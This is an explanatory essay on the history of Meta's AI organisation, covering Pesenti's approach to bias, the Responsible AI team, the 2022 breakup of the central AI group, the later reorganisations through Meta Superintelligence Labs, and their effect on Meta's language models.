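Pesenti thought engineers could not remove all bias, because intelligence depends on quick judgements from incomplete information. He wanted them to decide which biases were unacceptable, train systems to avoid those, and keep checking the results. He later said on Gradient Dissent that image generators were so biased when asked for a "CEO" or an "assistant" that companies could not use them in products.

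Facebook's Responsible AI team worked on problems of this kind. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led Applied Machine Learning, started the team in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The team's best-known tool was Fairness Flow, which compared how a model performed for different groups of people. Engineers could use it to check, for example, whether a hate-speech detector wrongly flagged one group's posts more often than another's. People still had to decide whether a difference was unfair and what to do about it.

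In a March 2021 MIT Technology Review article, *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, Karen Hao argued that the team had concentrated on bias while neglecting misinformation and political polarisation. In her account, tackling those problems would have meant changing the ranking systems that kept people on the site, and Facebook's leaders did not want to risk its growth. She also reported that fairness checks were still largely optional for product teams.

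In one of her examples, some policy staff objected on grounds of fairness to a system for detecting misinformation if it would affect conservative users more than liberal ones. But if one group shares more false stories, an accurate detector will flag more of its posts. Making the effect equal would mean overlooking some of the false stories.

Facebook answered that other teams, which it called integrity teams, dealt with misinformation. This is a fair point about the division of labour, and FAIR's language models were helping with that work. But it does not fully answer Hao. Her main complaint was that the company had avoided asking whether its ranking system encouraged people to write and share harmful posts, which is a different task from removing them.

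It is unclear whether anyone in Pesenti's organisation worked on catastrophic risks, such as an AI system that people could no longer control. He described no such project in his interviews with Knight, Turck or Gradient Dissent. But none of the interviewers asked him for a list of the lab's safety research, and FAIR's researchers were largely free to choose their subjects. He told Turck that solving today's problems would also help protect people from "potential side effects in the far future". When Knight asked about export controls on AI, he opposed them as impractical and likely to slow research, but said that researchers should keep considering how others might misuse their work.

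## What did the 2022 decentralisation change, and did it last?

On 2 June 2022 Meta broke up the AI organisation that Pesenti had run for four years and moved many of its teams into the company's product groups. Much of the new structure was gone within two years. Meta created a company-wide team for generative AI in February 2023, dispersed the Responsible AI team that November and moved FAIR again in January 2024. Meta's language models fell behind those of its rivals, but the 2022 breakup was probably not the main cause.

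### Where each team went

Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer and head of Reality Labs, announced the changes in a post that Meta published on its AI website.

| Team | Its work | New home |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | fairness and related harms | Social Impact |
| AI for Product | user safety, recommendations, advertising and commerce | product engineering |
| AI4AR | AI for augmented reality | the extended reality team in Reality Labs |
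| FAIR | fundamental research | Reality Labs Research |
| AI Platform | probably shared machine-learning tools | not announced |

Social Impact was an odd place to put the Responsible AI team. According to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Social Impact made tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platforms. The ranking and moderation models that most needed fairness checks were going to product engineering. Working in a separate group can make reviewers more independent, but these checks had been largely optional, so the team had to persuade engineers who now worked in another part of the company.

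Bosworth wrote that FAIR's mission and charter would "remain unchanged", including its commitment to open science. The Decoder's *Meta AI research becomes part of Metaverse's Reality Labs division* reported that the lab kept its leaders, though Meta changed what its initials stood for. The article also gave reasons why Reality Labs would want AI researchers. Its headsets used image recognition to track the wearer's hands, and it was developing a wristband that turned nerve signals into computer commands. These are good reasons to give Reality Labs some AI staff, but they don't explain why it should have all of FAIR, whose work on language and translation served every part of Meta.

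AI Platform is missing from Bosworth's list of moves, although he praised the team earlier in the same post. No public account confirms where the team went, but it most likely joined the infrastructure division, as AML's infrastructure engineers had in 2018. There is some support for this in a Reuters investigation carried by the Cyprus Mail (2023), which found that Meta's executives began reorganising the AI units in the spring of 2022 and named two new heads of engineering, one of whom, Santosh Janardhan, ran infrastructure.

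Pesenti's organisation does not seem to have belonged to Reality Labs before June. When Schroepfer announced in September 2021 that he would step down as chief technology officer, he oversaw Pesenti's organisation as well as infrastructure and virtual reality (Fortune, 2021). Bosworth succeeded him and continued to run Reality Labs, so for a few months Pesenti's organisation probably reported to Bosworth without being part of that division. Bosworth's post fits this reading, since he presented the transfers of FAIR and AI4AR to Reality Labs as changes.

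### Why break up a central group?

Bosworth wrote that the central organisation had helped in some areas but had made it hard to build AI deeply into the products. He credited Pesenti with seeing this problem and blamed it on the "last mile", the work of getting a successful method into a product.

Suppose a central team finds a better way to rank videos and hands it to the engineers who run Instagram. The engineers have to fit the method to their own data, make it fast enough for live use and keep it running. If they lack the time or expertise, the method goes unused. The central team can't finish the job alone because it doesn't control the product. Bosworth tried to solve this by putting the people who understood the methods in the same group as the people who ran the service.

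Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon had doubted in 2016 that one applied group could serve every product, and Pesenti had been moving towards a similar view. In July 2019 Pesenti told the VentureBeat conference that he wanted to make "every single engineer" in the organisation a machine learning engineer, and that the number had tripled in a year. If machine learning becomes an ordinary engineering skill, a company has less need for a separate organisation to supply it.

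The DeepLearning.AI article drew a general rule from this, that a central team can share lessons, set standards and build common tools while a technology is new, and that each business unit can hire and manage its own experts once it matures. The article cited a Wall Street Journal figure that 37 per cent of large AI companies had a central AI group in 2019, and it took recent reorganisations at Meta and elsewhere as signs that centralisation had held companies back. This evidence is thin, because companies reorganise for many reasons and the figure doesn't show whether those without a central group did any better.

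Meta also needed to improve the AI in its main business quickly. TikTok was taking users' attention, and Apple's new privacy rules had made it harder to target advertisements. Four people told Reuters that a shortage of suitable computing capacity was slowing Meta's response to both. The Verge's *Meta’s head of AI to depart in group reorg* linked the reorganisation to competition with TikTok. Bosworth didn't mention TikTok, but he moved the recommendations and advertising staff straight into product engineering, as one would expect if he was worried about it.

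### What was to protect long-term work?

Product groups might use their new AI experts for quick improvements and neglect slower work, so Bosworth required each group to invest in "a balanced portfolio" that supported existing systems and also advanced the field. The teams bringing new methods into products would be called AI Innovation Centers, and Pineau would lead a group of AI leaders from across the company to evaluate progress.

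He did not say what would count as balanced. Without a minimum share of staff, money or computing power, a product group could defend almost any mix. Calling a team an innovation centre did not protect it either, because the product group would still control its work.

Accounts of the powers of Pineau's group differ. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* described a team of AI leads who would report to her. The Decoder expected the group to steer the work as well as evaluate it. Bosworth himself mentioned only evaluation. If the leads still reported to managers in the product groups, as the rest of the plan implies, Pineau could warn Bosworth or Zuckerberg that a group was neglecting research but could not make it change.

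In February 2023, Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said, "Basically all of our AI capacity is going towards ads, feeds and Reels." Reels is Meta's competitor to TikTok. She was talking about computing power, and the split may have been just as lopsided before the reorganisation, but it doesn't look like a balanced portfolio. Neither the AI Innovation Centers nor the findings of Pineau's group seem to appear in later coverage of Meta's restructurings.

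### Pesenti's departure

Bosworth announced in the same post that Pesenti would leave in mid-June, after helping with the first stage of the transition. He wrote that Pesenti had spent several months putting the plan in place. Axios wrote more cautiously that Pesenti had "helped design" the new structure.

Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's chief operating officer, had announced her resignation the day before. Axios called the reorganisation unrelated to it, which is believable for the restructuring itself because it had been planned for months.

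It is harder to tell whether Pesenti wanted to leave. The plan abolished his job, so it was natural for him to go, and an employer's farewell message would be unlikely to mention a quarrel. But there is no evidence that Meta forced him out, and his 2019 remarks suggest that he believed in the plan. He later founded Sizzle AI, a startup that makes a study app for students.

### The return of a central team

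OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than three months later, Zuckerberg announced a top-level team for generative AI, which produces text and images, and said it would "turbocharge" the company's work. Two people familiar with the team told Reuters that it was concentrating on a foundation model, a core system that a company can adapt for many products.

Bosworth's argument for decentralisation the previous June did not suit foundation models. A system for ranking Instagram videos is of little use elsewhere, so it makes sense for Instagram's engineers to own it. But a foundation model is expensive to train and can serve every product, so a company has good reason to build it once, in one place. Google also centralised its AI work, merging its two labs, DeepMind and Google Brain.

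FAIR, still inside Reality Labs, had meanwhile developed the language model Llama, which it released in February 2023. Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, credits Llama's successor, Llama 2, to Pineau and FAIR, while The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, credits the new generative AI group, GenAI. Perhaps FAIR researchers began the work and GenAI finished it. Both accounts attribute later versions to GenAI.

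Meta broke up the Responsible AI team in November 2023, about 17 months after the decentralisation had moved it. Most of its members went to GenAI and others to AI infrastructure. This put them closer to the engineers building the models, who might find their advice easier to use. But Meta no longer had a separate team whose main job was to find problems with its AI systems, and the move did little to make its older ranking models fairer.

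In January 2024, after FAIR had spent about 19 months in Reality Labs, Meta put it together with GenAI in the product organisation. A former FAIR leader described this to Goldman as a "blow". FAIR kept some independence, since Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) still described it as separate when Meta reorganised again in May 2025. That reorganisation split the generative AI staff between a products team and a team called AGI Foundations, although Pesenti had rejected the term "AGI". FAIR lost its multimedia team to AGI Foundations.

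Other parts of the 2022 design may have lasted longer. No report suggests that Meta moved the recommendation and advertising teams back out of product engineering. Reality Labs still exists under Bosworth, and Meta's *Andrew ‘Boz’ Bosworth* page calls it the company's "wearables and metaverse organisation".

### FAIR in Meta Superintelligence Labs

All three leaders Bosworth named in 2022 have since left. Bordes left for Helsing in early 2023. Pineau began directing the research division that year, according to Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025), an Associated Press report on her resignation. She announced in April 2025 that she would leave at the end of May, and later became chief AI officer at the Canadian company Cohere.

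LeCun ran the lab while Meta looked for a successor. It chose Rob Fergus, who had helped start FAIR and then spent five years at Google DeepMind, according to Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab*. Within weeks of Fergus's return, Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI teams.

| Period | Where FAIR was | Who led it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to January 2024 | Reality Labs Research | Pineau and Bordes, with LeCun; from 2023 Pineau |
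| January 2024 to June 2025 | the product organisation | Pineau, then Fergus |
| since June 2025 | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Fergus, at least at first |

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs on 30 June 2025, in a memo that Fortune (2025) quoted. The division included "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" and a new lab to build the next generation of models. Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, became head of the division, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, ran products and applied research. Meta again had one organisation for AI research and its main AI products. This one was far better funded than Pesenti's, as Meta had invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI alone.

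In August Wang split the division into four groups. FAIR would continue fundamental research, and its ideas could be used in the large models built by TBD Lab, which Wang led himself. The other two groups handled products and infrastructure. Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* reported that Meta dissolved AGI Foundations, a group about three months old. LeCun, still chief AI scientist, would now report to the 28-year-old Wang, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*.

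That October, Meta decided to cut about 600 AI jobs. Roth reported in The Verge that the cuts would affect FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, while TBD Lab kept hiring. LeCun's departure became public the next month, amid what Fortune (2025) called "sweeping changes" to the company's AI strategy. He then founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris, which develops systems meant to understand the physical world.

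FAIR was still one of the division's four groups in late 2026, but it is unclear who leads it. Fergus is the last person Meta is known to have put in charge. In June 2026 Meta hired Dawn Song, a computer security expert at the University of California, Berkeley, as vice president of AI research. Her title, as given in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone* (Chow, 2026), is close to the one Pineau held. But according to Wallstreetcn's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, Song reports to Friedman and brought colleagues from her company Virtue AI to work on the security of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. That sounds more like applied research than FAIR's work.

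### Did the split slow Meta's language models?

Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees in April 2025, and several of them thought FAIR had been declining for years. She reports that the move to Reality Labs led many researchers to leave. If so, Meta may have lost people it needed a few months later, when ChatGPT appeared. She does not say how many left, though, and former employees are more likely than those who stayed to think a lab has got worse. FAIR also had about 1,000 employees by then, perhaps three times as many as in 2020, but its problem was that it had lost influence and leading researchers.

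FAIR's output doesn't suggest a slowdown after the reorganisation either. The lab had released OPT-175B a month before it. In November 2022 it released Galactica, a language model for scientific text. Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it produced racist and inaccurate material. Llama followed about three months later and was, according to Goldman, the first freely available model to rival those of the leading companies.

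More than half of the Llama paper's 14 authors had left Meta within six months, and two of them went on to co-found the French company Mistral AI. The Information, a technology news site, attributed many of these exits to a fight over computing power with another Meta research team, whose rival model the company later abandoned. Someone in Pesenti's old job might have had the authority to settle such a dispute early. But both teams were doing research, so Pineau may have had that authority too, and it isn't known whether anyone asked her to use it.

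Hardware better explains why Meta was slow to turn research into products. Until 2022 the company ran most of its AI work on ordinary processors, which are poorly suited to it, and on a chip of its own design. By 2021 this approach was slower and less efficient than using graphics processing units (GPUs), which most of the industry used. Meta cancelled a large-scale rollout of its own chip and ordered billions of dollars' worth of GPUs from Nvidia. It then had to redesign its data centres, because the new machines needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times the networking capacity. The overhaul added about $4 billion a quarter to its capital spending.

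In September 2022, Janardhan was still describing "a significant gap in our tooling, workflows and processes". The decisions that caused this gap predated the June reorganisation. They held FAIR back less, because it had the thousands of GPUs in the Research SuperCluster. So the hardware shortage can explain why Meta had no chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, but not why a research team would train a weaker model.

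Meta also gave generative AI products little priority until ChatGPT came out, four people told Reuters, although FAIR had been publishing prototypes since late 2021. A Meta spokesman replied that several teams had been building such products for more than a year. If the four were right, the neglect began under the central organisation and continued after its breakup. The breakup was meant to bring research into products faster, but it came only six months before ChatGPT's release, which gave it little time to take effect.

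The split has even less to do with Llama 4, which drew heavy criticism in April 2025. By then GenAI had run the Llama models for more than a year, and FAIR was mostly not involved. The former employees mainly complained about this later period, when they say Meta moved resources from open-ended research to products and gave FAIR less computing power than GenAI. Meta would not comment on how it divided computing power.

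LeCun told Goldman that FAIR was making "a new beginning" and that GenAI's existence freed the lab to work on long-term problems. He had an interest in defending the lab, and his departure seven months later makes his optimism less persuasive. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer whose team lost its jobs in 2022, said it would be "great if FAIR disappears". He thought companies should pay universities for fundamental research and keep their own labs close to the product teams.
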